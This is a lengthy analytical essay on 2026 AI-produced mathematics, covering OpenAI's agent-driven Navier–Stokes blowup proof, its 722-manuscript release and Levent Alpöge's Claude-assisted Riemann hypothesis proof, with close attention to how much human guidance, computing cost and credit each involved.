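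The agents used a thin, spinning vortex that shrinks and speeds up. Let λ be the square root of the time left before the blowup. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives the vortex a radius of about λ, a length of about λ^(1−δ) and a speed of about 1/λ^(1+δ), where 0 < δ < 1/200. As λ falls to zero, the speed becomes infinite and the vortex grows longer and longer relative to its width. Its energy is roughly its volume times the square of its speed, or λ^(1−3δ), which falls to zero, so the blowup doesn't need infinite energy. The vortex alone would still require an infinite force, so the agents added rapid oscillations whose average effect cancels the infinite part.

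Lei and Ren also mention in one line, without naming the equation, that Alpöge and Buckmaster have since announced a blowup with no force.

### A year on the forced route

Since 2013 most researchers have looked for blowups by simulating a promising flow on a computer and then proving that the numerical errors don't matter. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who took a different route. They build a flow from infinitely many layers, each of which is smooth and has a smooth force, so that the combined flow blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. However, the combined force was rough, which the Clay rules don't allow. (In the same way, adding infinitely many smooth waves can produce a curve with corners.)

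Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make the force smooth. By Buckmaster's account, they used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the newer GPT-6 Astra only to write up and audit their arguments. For most of the year they progressed slowly, working through the literature and improving preliminary results until they had a blowup for the equations of fluid flow in a porous material. Then on 15 August they got blowups for both the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids that move because of differences in density, and the three-dimensional Euler equations.

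A week later they had a version of the Euler proof that Lean accepted, though Buckmaster called the first draft Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". They also believed they had proved blowup for a form of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but Lean had not finished checking that proof.

These are clearly assisted results. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had supplied the strategy, Buckmaster and Alpöge chose to pursue it and worked up through simpler equations, and the models wrote much of the proof. Buckmaster credited the two Madrid mathematicians with the basic idea. So did Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem. He told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story.

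### OpenAI's account of the week

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August, and on 1 September it decided to try the model on every open Millennium problem. It has not published an interaction card for what followed, but OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) contains enough detail for a rough one:

| What people at OpenAI did | What the AI did |
|---|---|
| Gave groups of agents the open Millennium problems and a few others, with Navier–Stokes versions A and B going to different groups from C and D | Began work on all of them |
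| Added a set of easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations | Nearly 100 agents found an Euler blowup with no outside force in about 50 hours |
| Decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler proof | Worked on Navier–Stokes in several groups |
| Encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and switched them to a further trained version of the model | Produced partial results |
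| Had Codex collect the most useful insights from each group, and used them in new prompts | A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof |
| Handed the proof to GPT-6 Astra | Wrote and checked a Lean version in 17 hours |

The agents finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. On Navier–Stokes they exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, out of about 300 billion across all the problems.

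OpenAI's post gives these token counts but no cost. Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars, and company executives told reporters it was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, a figure from the same day's news conference.

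The programmer Simon Willison (2026) got the same $15 million by pricing all 300 billion tokens at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, so that figure probably covers every problem OpenAI tried. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

### What Buckmaster learned

Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI twice on 6 September. By his account, somebody showed him a prompt and told him that the model had received only the problem statement. But as the conversation went on, Bubeck's colleagues sent in corrections. They said that an entire team had been working on the problem, and that it had tried several things, started with the unforced version, and given the model easier problems first, including Euler. They also said that Codex had written the prompt and that the team had used an enormous amount of computing power.

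Two days later OpenAI published the account above, which confirms most of this. It also rules out Scientific American's early report that OpenAI had finished the work with a single prompt.

The word "forced" had alarmed Buckmaster, because almost nobody else he knew of was trying that route and he doubted that a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI says that it gave the forced and unforced versions to separate groups of agents, but not when each group started. If all the groups started together, OpenAI needed no tip, since the forced versions, C and D, are in the official problem statement. If staff added the forced versions only after hearing about Buckmaster and Alpöge's approach, they gave the agents a strategy that had taken other people years to develop.

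The mathematics partly supports OpenAI. Its agents' Euler theorem involves no force, so it differs from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and Bubeck told reporters that the agents had proved it in a totally different way. According to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, he also said he was surprised to learn on the call that the two mathematicians had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different".

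On Navier–Stokes itself, though, Bubeck accepted that the agents' method was similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Alpöge began reading the proof that evening. In a post that eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) reprints, he wrote that it looked closer to an unreleased Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than to the one they had released. Neither observation proves that anything leaked, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their rough-force results and OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet.

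### Drafts in the training data

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. When Buckmaster asked OpenAI about this, the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not say whether it had been trained on their sessions. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

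A model could benefit from a draft either by looking it up or by having trained on it. A model that has trained on a draft may reproduce its ideas without anybody at the company knowing. The timing allows for this, because OpenAI was still training the model two weeks after the pair's breakthrough. The account settings might rule it out. Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default and that people with personal accounts can opt out, but Live Science could not establish which kind of account Buckmaster had used.

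A draft in the training data would count against autonomy in a way that ordinary textbooks do not, because it would be a hint about one particular problem. Such a draft could explain only part of the result. Buckmaster and Alpöge had no proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations, so the agents must have found the last part some other way. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone, though he objected to how the company had handled authorship. He has called for an independent investigation.

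### What a rumour is worth

The rumour that started all this was wrong. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace it and found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading it could point to a source outside the company. In posts reprinted by eChai Ventures, he says the original rumour was that Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, to be true. For Navier–Stokes, "true" would presumably mean that flows always stay smooth. Anyone who believed that would have concentrated on versions A and B of the problem, but the agents found their proof in C and D.

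OpenAI's mathematicians may have heard something more accurate. Peter Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, a post on his Columbia University blog, repeats a rumour that Alpöge told colleagues at Anthropic he was close to a solution, and that the news reached OpenAI, possibly with some information about the method. Altman said the rumours had been on the internet, but Woit could find none there from 1 September, and the earliest public one he knew of appeared on 4 September.

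A tip that a problem is solvable is very different from a tip about how to solve it. Suppose a problem has ten plausible routes, only one of which works, and exploring each one properly costs $5 million. A team that knows the right route spends $5 million, while a team that has to search for it spends $27.5 million on average. Hearing that somebody has solved the problem doesn't change that average, because all ten routes still look equally good. But it may persuade the team to start, and to carry on after the first five routes have failed.

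A rumour that a problem is solvable mostly affects whether anybody pays for the search. The resulting proof is still nearly as good as evidence of what the system can do, because the agents had to find every step. A rumour about the route would weaken that evidence much more, because it would remove most of the search. An agent given a forced version of Navier–Stokes knows to look for a blowup, which is the kind of hint Gowers valued so highly in the unit distance problem, and also has a useful tool for making one.

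Willison compares the situation to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched bug can now be enough for somebody to set agents looking for it. Terence Tao raises a similar worry about mathematics in Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough*, saying that a mere rumour can now "trigger a massive amount of AI-powered effort" before the original researchers have finished, and that mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. He had also written, after reading Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers, that there seemed to be no obstacle in principle to extending their methods to Navier–Stokes, and that somebody with enough computing power could perhaps do this by brute force.

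The rumour also affected the denominator of OpenAI's success rate. OpenAI says that it tried all six open Millennium problems, and it announced a solution to one. Most announcements include less about failures. But one in six is not a fair success rate, because the staff moved agents off the other problems as soon as the Euler result came in. Nobody knows what those agents would have found with the same time and money.

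### How "very little" can be true

People contributed almost nothing by volume. Even if OpenAI's staff had typed a thousand pages of instructions, that would be about one token for every 200,000 that the agents produced on Navier–Stokes. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person supplied a lemma, a formula or the idea of the vortex. As far as anyone can tell, the AI did the mathematics, as the phrase "very little human input" implies.

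OpenAI did more than type in the problem and wait. Its staff chose easier problems, recognised that one success made another more likely, moved thousands of agents, passed along the Euler proof, and arranged for the groups to share what they had learned. This is strategic guidance, even though it went to groups of agents rather than a single chatbot. Each decision can be stated in a sentence, but it can redirect millions of dollars' worth of searching.

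Some of the human decisions gave the agents more information than others. Any expert would suggest trying Euler before Navier–Stokes, since researchers often work on the two together. "Put more effort where you are making progress" is general advice that OpenAI could have written into the scaffold beforehand. Handing over the Euler proof was more specific, but the agents had produced that proof themselves. The Codex summaries also drew on the agents' own results, although people decided when to make them, and OpenAI says that the winning group "was guided in such a way". In OpenAI's First Proof entry, too, its staff had sometimes encouraged a model to return to its earlier ideas.

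We also can't tell much about the human input from the fact that Codex wrote the prompt. Someone still had to tell Codex what the prompt was for, and an AI can include a human's hint in a prompt it writes. We would need to see what the prompts contained, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes post only describes them, while its unit distance paper reproduces its prompts.

Only unguided runs of the same model could show whether the staff's decisions were essential or just saved time and money, and OpenAI has not reported any. Each run costs millions of dollars, so nobody is likely to repeat the search many times. A later model may not be a fair test, because its training data may well include the published proof.

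The less famous Euler proof is therefore better evidence of what the agents can do without guidance. OpenAI reports that it posed the question and that nearly 100 agents answered it, and it mentions no change of direction in between. The Navier–Stokes proof is stronger evidence of what a company can achieve with such agents, a good team and a very large budget. The budget is a human contribution too, though not a mathematical one. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by one of Woit's readers, thinks nobody knows the limits of current models because measuring them costs too much.

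Descriptions of the result have varied accordingly. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the agents as working "largely autonomously", while Quanta Magazine calls them autonomous agents under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. That description is better than Bubeck's because it tells readers there is some human work to ask about.

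### Woit's proposal

The day after the announcement, Woit suggested that mathematicians adopt a rule from experimental science, where physicists have to describe their apparatus as well as their result. He argued that anyone who gets a theorem from AI agents should likewise explain in detail how they used the agents. For Navier–Stokes, he wanted to know which agents and training data OpenAI had used, what prompts it had given the agents, and when.

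Woit wanted the records so that other mathematicians could learn the method, and he thought they would help to resolve questions of priority. They would also help journals, since a theorem that somebody got by typing "solve problem X" might deserve different treatment from one that depended on original human insight. The records weren't needed to establish correctness, because anybody can check a proof without knowing where it came from.

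Some of Woit's readers disagreed. Andrew pointed out that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration reproducible. A mathematician who has an idea while putting the bins out can publish the proof without saying how she got the idea. Michael Bussmann asked why people should demand more of a language model than of a colleague, and noted that few people could afford to repeat a $10 million experiment anyway.

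These are good objections to requiring a history for every theorem, but they are weaker when a company presents a theorem as evidence about its product. A mathematician who publishes a theorem is usually not also claiming to have found it with very little help. OpenAI wrote that its goal in releasing the result was to report on its models' progress, so how the model reached the proof is part of the company's claim.

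Enforcement is harder. One reader observed that companies can ignore the request because academic mathematicians account for little of their income. The rule would also have to apply to everyone. Another reader complained that Alpöge had not released prompts or transcripts for his own earlier results with Claude, including the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it used. Publishing the prompts with their dates would let others see when the first group started on version C, whether anyone had mentioned forcing to it, and what the winning group had read before it found the proof. Dated prompts could not show whether the pair's drafts had reached the training data, which is why Woit also asked about that.

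## OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

By 21 September, the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI maths release*, and said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the release is better evidence of what the model can do alone than the Navier–Stokes proof, which took thousands of agents and a week of decisions by OpenAI's staff.

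### What OpenAI published

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 "families". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the results closest to computer science, shows that one family can contain several manuscripts. In one family, the main paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that the standard approximate methods for many optimisation problems are the best possible. Companion papers prove some of the conjecture's consequences directly. One consequence concerns finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. A simple method always finds a set at most twice as large as necessary. The model proved that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can do it unless P = NP.

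Another family in the release is on a smaller scale. It is about Snaky, a six-square shape that one player tries to complete in a game related to noughts and crosses. A count of 372 gives both families the same weight.

Published totals differ slightly. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day, so some reports give 719. Quanta Magazine counted 377 results instead of 372, possibly because the family numbering runs to at least 376 and seems to skip a few numbers.

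### One prompt, three hours

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, at least 6,500 times as many, so a typical result in the release can't have come from a swarm of 10,000 agents.

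With only one prompt, people can't redirect the agent when it gets stuck, give it a lemma, or ask it to clarify a step. They can still help beforehand, by choosing a suitable problem or putting a hint in the prompt, and afterwards, by deciding which answers to publish. They could also run the same prompt repeatedly. OpenAI's announcement mentions statistics on how many problems it tried, but these don't show how many times it tried each one.

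News reports disagree about how many of the results came from one prompt and one agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) says "almost all", while Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) says "most". The difference could matter a great deal for a particular theorem, but it matters less for the release as a whole, since even "most" would mean well over a hundred results without any steering.

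### How often the model succeeded

Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The remaining 10% presumably involved some other kind of progress.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full or special-case solution | About 335 | 8.4% |
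| A full solution only | About 234 | 5.9% |

By comparison, Aletheia produced something new on 0.6% of its 700 Erdős problems, and DeepMind's later agent resolved 2.5% of 353. The problem sets differed, so these rates don't measure how much better OpenAI's model is. Leech and colleagues also point out that 9.3% is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A model's success rate depends heavily on who chose the problems and how. For example, adding 4,000 conjectures the model couldn't resolve would have halved OpenAI's rate.

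The average of three hours has a similar limitation, because it covers only the successful attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the whole run would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million at Leech and colleagues' prices. The failures could easily have cost more, since an agent can stop once it finds a proof.

### Why a bulk run is good evidence of autonomy

OpenAI never said how many problems it had tried alongside the unit distance conjecture, so vzocca could call that proof a lucky accident. The October release makes that argument much harder to defend, because the process succeeded on about one open problem in eleven, across most areas of mathematics.

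The number of problems also limits how much help people can have given. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, 39 days before the release, so the model averaged more than 100 problems a day. A mathematician who spent a week guiding it on each problem would have needed about 77 years. An hour on each would have taken about 18 people working full-time for the whole period. People could not have given every problem the months of work that Alpöge spent with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

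That argument applies only to the typical result. OpenAI could still have given special attention to a few dozen problems it particularly wanted to solve, and those would be the ones in the headlines. So a uniform procedure matters as well as a large number of attempted problems. A company that says it treated every problem alike has to list its exceptions, and OpenAI listed two. An unlisted hint for one theorem would make that claim false, whereas a company could give a good deal of help and still describe it as "very little human input".

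Outsiders can check only a little of this. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results. OpenAI calls the summaries "reasoning traces", a term Leech and colleagues consider misleading because the summaries are compressed accounts of the attempts.

Ten prompts would be a small sample even if OpenAI had picked them at random. If a fifth of all the prompts contained a useful hint, ten chosen at random would still contain no useful hints about 11% of the time. OpenAI chose which ten to publish, so they are even weaker evidence about the rest. Publishing all the prompts would be easy, and it would let mathematicians check for human help much better than they can from the finished proofs.

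Rerunning the procedure would be better still. Many mathematics departments could afford to run one agent for a few hours, unlike the Navier–Stokes search. They could take fifty of the problems, write their own plain statements of them, and see how many the same model solved without internet access. Its training would predate the published proofs, so it could not have learned them. But the departments would need access to the model, and on 6 October OpenAI said only that it was working to release the model responsibly.

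The results also aren't 372 separate trials. One manuscript settles whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Its proof relies on two other new results in the release, Leech and colleagues report. Unless somebody connected the papers afterwards, the agent must have had access to those results when it started. The same model produced them, so access to them isn't a human hint in the ordinary sense. But it resembles OpenAI's staff giving the Euler proof to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and knowing which earlier result to pass on can be valuable.

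### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result in the release is one of the two that OpenAI listed as exceptions. The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that their real part is always exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the edge of this strip, and that region gets narrower further up. The model proved in 199 pages that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip.

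This tightens the bound on how far the number of primes below x can be from its predicted value. The new bound is about x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would lower it to about x^(1/2). For example, there are roughly 10^38 primes below 10^40. The new bound on the error is around 10^35, compared with around 10^20 under the full hypothesis.

Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford thought it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far "by quite a margin". (Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis overtook it the following month.)

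The proof doesn't introduce new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and some of those ideas came from earlier work by Dunn and Radziwiłł. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. As with the unit distance proof, experts knew the ideas but had no reason to expect this combination of them to work.

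It is only partly clear how the procedure differed. One difference, Constantin reports, is that a human edited the write-up for readability after the proof was complete. Leech and colleagues suspect that the result also took far more than three hours of computing, which they infer from OpenAI's remark that the result fell outside the standard procedure.

If OpenAI's average is a mean over all 372 results, including the quasi-Riemann proof, the whole release would have used about 1,100 hours. Even if that proof had taken all of them, it would have needed at most about 7.4 billion tokens by Leech and colleagues' conversion, less than 6% of the number used for Navier–Stokes. That many tokens would still be enough for hundreds of agents, and people could have directed them.

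The other exception is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. The Hodge conjecture is another Millennium problem, so this result is also among the most likely to attract attention. Anyone using the release to argue for the model's autonomy should therefore rely on the hundreds of ordinary results and set these two aside. Excluding them hardly changes the success rate.

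### Errors and formal proofs

After OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, 300 of the remaining 719 (about 42%) had a formal proof of their main result in Lean. The figures come from The Verge, as summarised in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues", and promised to add more proofs as it obtained them, so the share could rise from its October level.

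Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had borrowed. Leech and colleagues count 14 other manuscripts that OpenAI had repaired by 10 October. That makes 17 manuscripts with known problems, or 2.4%, though the true number must have been higher because nobody could have read all 722 carefully in four days. By comparison, mathematicians found more than two-thirds of the Aletheia answers they graded to be fundamentally flawed.

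The withdrawals would lower the success rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%, even if they removed three problems from the count. Counting only results with a Lean proof is much stricter, and gives a rate of about 3.9% if the formal proofs are spread evenly over the problems. That is still higher than the rates DeepMind reported for the Erdős problems.

A Lean proof doesn't show that its formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the formal statements in the release. The match is easy to check for the quasi-Riemann result, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Checking could be slow for problems about objects that Mathlib doesn't define.

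The repairs also affect how autonomous the results are. If a reader found the gap, that person contributed to the repaired theorem, though perhaps very little if the gap was only a misprint. OpenAI keeps earlier versions of every manuscript public, so mathematicians can at least see what changed.

### Work for other people

Signal Desk reports that more than three dozen mathematicians used words such as "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented" when they spoke to The Verge. Some of them objected to the release altogether. The Association for Human Mathematics wrote in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." The association accused OpenAI of ignoring the central request of its own advisers.

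Those advisers are the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On 29 September they asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, because this could create "a two-tier system". They also asked for the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI published the ten prompts and an average cost. It defended the testing by saying that evaluating unreleased models helps it develop tools for scientists sooner.

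The request for records and the objection to private models are about evidence as well as fairness. Others need the records to check whether OpenAI followed its procedure, and the model to repeat it. The complaint that mathematicians didn't ask for the work may be a good reason for OpenAI to behave differently, but it is irrelevant to how autonomous the proofs are.

In late October, four mathematicians announced a public project to rewrite the manuscripts, which they said "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations". Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (*oai-math-revised*, 2026) invited anyone from students to professors to take part, and asked for volunteers to review revisions in each field.

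Incomplete citations deprive people of credit and make it harder to judge what the model invented. For example, a reader who didn't know Richard Schwartz's paper would have been far too impressed by the Möbius band proof in First Proof's second round, which didn't cite it. However, a missing citation doesn't mean that anyone helped the model during the attempt, since a proof can be entirely autonomous and still rely heavily on one person's published idea.

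OpenAI replied on 26 October, when it announced three more results. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described OpenAI's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which people still have to turn into understanding. OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", each organising a group to study one of the new results, and had let them advise on how to release that result.

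This is a sensible and fairly candid answer to the complaint about digestion, since it amounts to admitting that a correct proof may be of little use until somebody has explained it. It is less helpful on attribution. Under the rule Woit proposed in September, raw data should come with a description of the apparatus, which here would mean the prompts, the number of runs and any earlier results available to the agent.

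Unlike DeepMind, OpenAI has named no human authors on its mathematical results since May, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. When the magazine asked about one of the papers, a spokesperson said it was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". David Holmes, one of the writers of the Leiden Declaration, told the column that an author traditionally has the idea, writes the text, takes responsibility for mistakes, and answers questions afterwards. For the October manuscripts, the model produced the ideas and the text, and it is often unclear which person, if any, will take responsibility for mistakes and answer questions.

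Experts may need far longer to understand and properly reference the manuscripts than the model took to produce them. If each manuscript took an expert a week, all 722 would take about 14 years of full-time work. That is roughly 26 times as many hours as the computing behind the 372 results, measured in hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dunn and Radziwiłł are among the number theorists who have been working out what the quasi-Riemann proof means. They had supplied some of its techniques years earlier but, as far as anyone has reported, had no part in producing the proof.

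## The Riemann hypothesis: a mathematician working with Claude

Most of the proofs in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced as an expert working closely with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, which limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to about √x. Alpöge also proved the generalised hypothesis, which is the same claim about a family of related functions that mathematicians use to count primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7.

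On 20 November, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with a four-page note but no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge did not want to post anything so unreadable.

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. The Lean proof passed its checks within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported from MIT that evening that every file compiled without errors and that two independently written checkers accepted the proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate programs had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly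 the statement in Mathlib, so there is also no doubt that it states the Riemann hypothesis correctly.

The main evidence about who had which idea is Alpöge's note.

### Counting zeros and dividing by primes

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who found a simpler way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. This version amounts to a limit on how many solutions an equation can have. Stepanov constructed a function that is zero several times at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at x = 2. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if the function is zero m times at each solution, there are at most d/m solutions. This repetition, or "multiplicity", makes the limit tight.

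For whole numbers, the counterpart of a repeated zero is repeated divisibility, as when 7 divides 343 three times. A nonzero whole number is at least as large as the product of the prime powers that divide it, so building a fairly small one that many primes divide many times would limit those primes. But mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, and Alpöge compares building such a number to differentiating whole numbers.

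The new proof uses theta lifts for this. A theta lift is a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another in a different setting. Using the output of one lift as the input of the next forms a chain, in which each lift mimics one more repetition. The length of the chain has to be chosen, and Claude suggested √X lifts for primes up to X.

A much simplified calculation shows why that length makes sense. Let E be the error in the predicted number of primes, and suppose that a chain of m links gives the inequality mE ≤ X + m². Dividing by m gives E ≤ X/m + m. As m grows, the first term on the right shrinks and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when m = √X, where it equals 2√X, which is about the size of error that the Riemann hypothesis allows.

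Alpöge said this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", then added, "what else could it be?" An expert who already had the idea of a chain and knew that the answer had to be near √X might well have guessed the length. Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such moments, and some of the others may be better evidence of Claude's originality.

### From 6 October to 16 November

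The note includes a timeline that Claude compiled. Its entries are dense, but in plain words the main ones are these:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | The "Stepanov determinant", which Mowshowitz describes as an OpenAI announcement |
| From 6 October | A determinant shows that a certain quantity can't be negative, which amounts to Stepanov's argument with each zero counted once |
| 9 October | Derivatives of a theta function turn out to be divisible by high powers of certain primes |
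| From 19 October | Work on carrying over an identity from finite number systems, where the sign of one term is enough to prove the result |
| 20 October | A definite switch to the von Mangoldt function, a standard weighted way of counting primes |
| 16 November | The generalised Riemann hypothesis |

The starting point was therefore another company's AI result. OpenAI's release included an argument with a weaker conclusion than one OpenAI had reached by a different method, so most readers had little reason to study it closely. Alpöge wrote that he immediately recognised it as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. An AI had supplied the argument, but it took a person with the right background to see what it resembled.

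As a student, he planned to work on the hypothesis decades later and tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. By his account, he had himself and Claude try to combine two quite different ideas from a "toy setting", a simpler problem of the same shape. The setting seems to be finite number systems, where André Weil and Pierre Deligne had proved versions of the hypothesis and Alpöge had a new, much simpler proof of their theorems. He then guided the work to "the right situation analogous to that toy setting".

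After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof needed theta lifts on larger groups of symmetries than he knew well, and he described himself as "out of my element". He said that for the parts where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a machine-written summary that might make no sense.

Someone who can't explain a step is unlikely to have supplied it, so these admissions are good evidence that Claude did a large part of the mathematics by itself. They also reduce the credit Alpöge can claim, which makes them more believable. But he works for the company that sells Claude, and the number theorist Persiflage (2026), in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, reads the note as effusive praise of it.

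All this makes the proof an assisted result, and a C4 on DeepMind's scale. The C might become an A if Claude could have produced the proof without his help, but people disagree about whether it could have.

### Could Claude have done it alone?

Gary Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) that the proof was not Claude's alone. He says that Alpöge is an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knows AI well, and that he did far more than type in "Solve Riemann" and wait. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, as saying that "Levent made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Marcus also says that the collaboration took months. That matches Alpöge's wider work with Claude, but the timeline for this proof covers only 41 days.

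Marcus also argues that the result depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of two million or more lines that took people years to write. This is true, and it may well limit what the proof implies about fields without such a library. But it is a weaker argument about autonomy, because people wrote Mathlib before anyone gave Claude this task, and it contains no hint about how to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

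Earlier failures give his main claim some support. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that an older Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis in August. OpenAI's agents didn't prove it in September, and in October the company's model got only as far as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

None of these attempts fairly tested what Claude could do in November. The August attempt was short and came before OpenAI's October argument, and OpenAI soon moved its agents from the September attempt to Navier–Stokes. So the failures make it somewhat more likely that Alpöge was needed, but a longer run with a newer model might have succeeded.

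His guidance may even have made the proof worse. Alpöge warned that he might have built "strange suboptimal choices" into the argument, and he expected much shorter ones to follow. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had worked with Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original length. This doesn't show that Alpöge's choices made the original so long, since Claude could have written a needlessly long proof without his guidance.

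The shorter version also shows that line count is a poor measure of anyone's contribution. Nearly all the 17 million lines came from Claude, but more than 99% of them were unnecessary, so they don't show that Claude did nearly everything. Turning mathematics into Lean is also the part that Claude least needs help with. Anthropic reports that in the Fermat project people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. Alpöge's decision to look for an analogue of the toy setting takes only a sentence to state, but the whole proof may have depended on it.

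Alpöge clearly needed Claude. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Very few people, if any, know all of that well enough to use it, and Alpöge says he does not.

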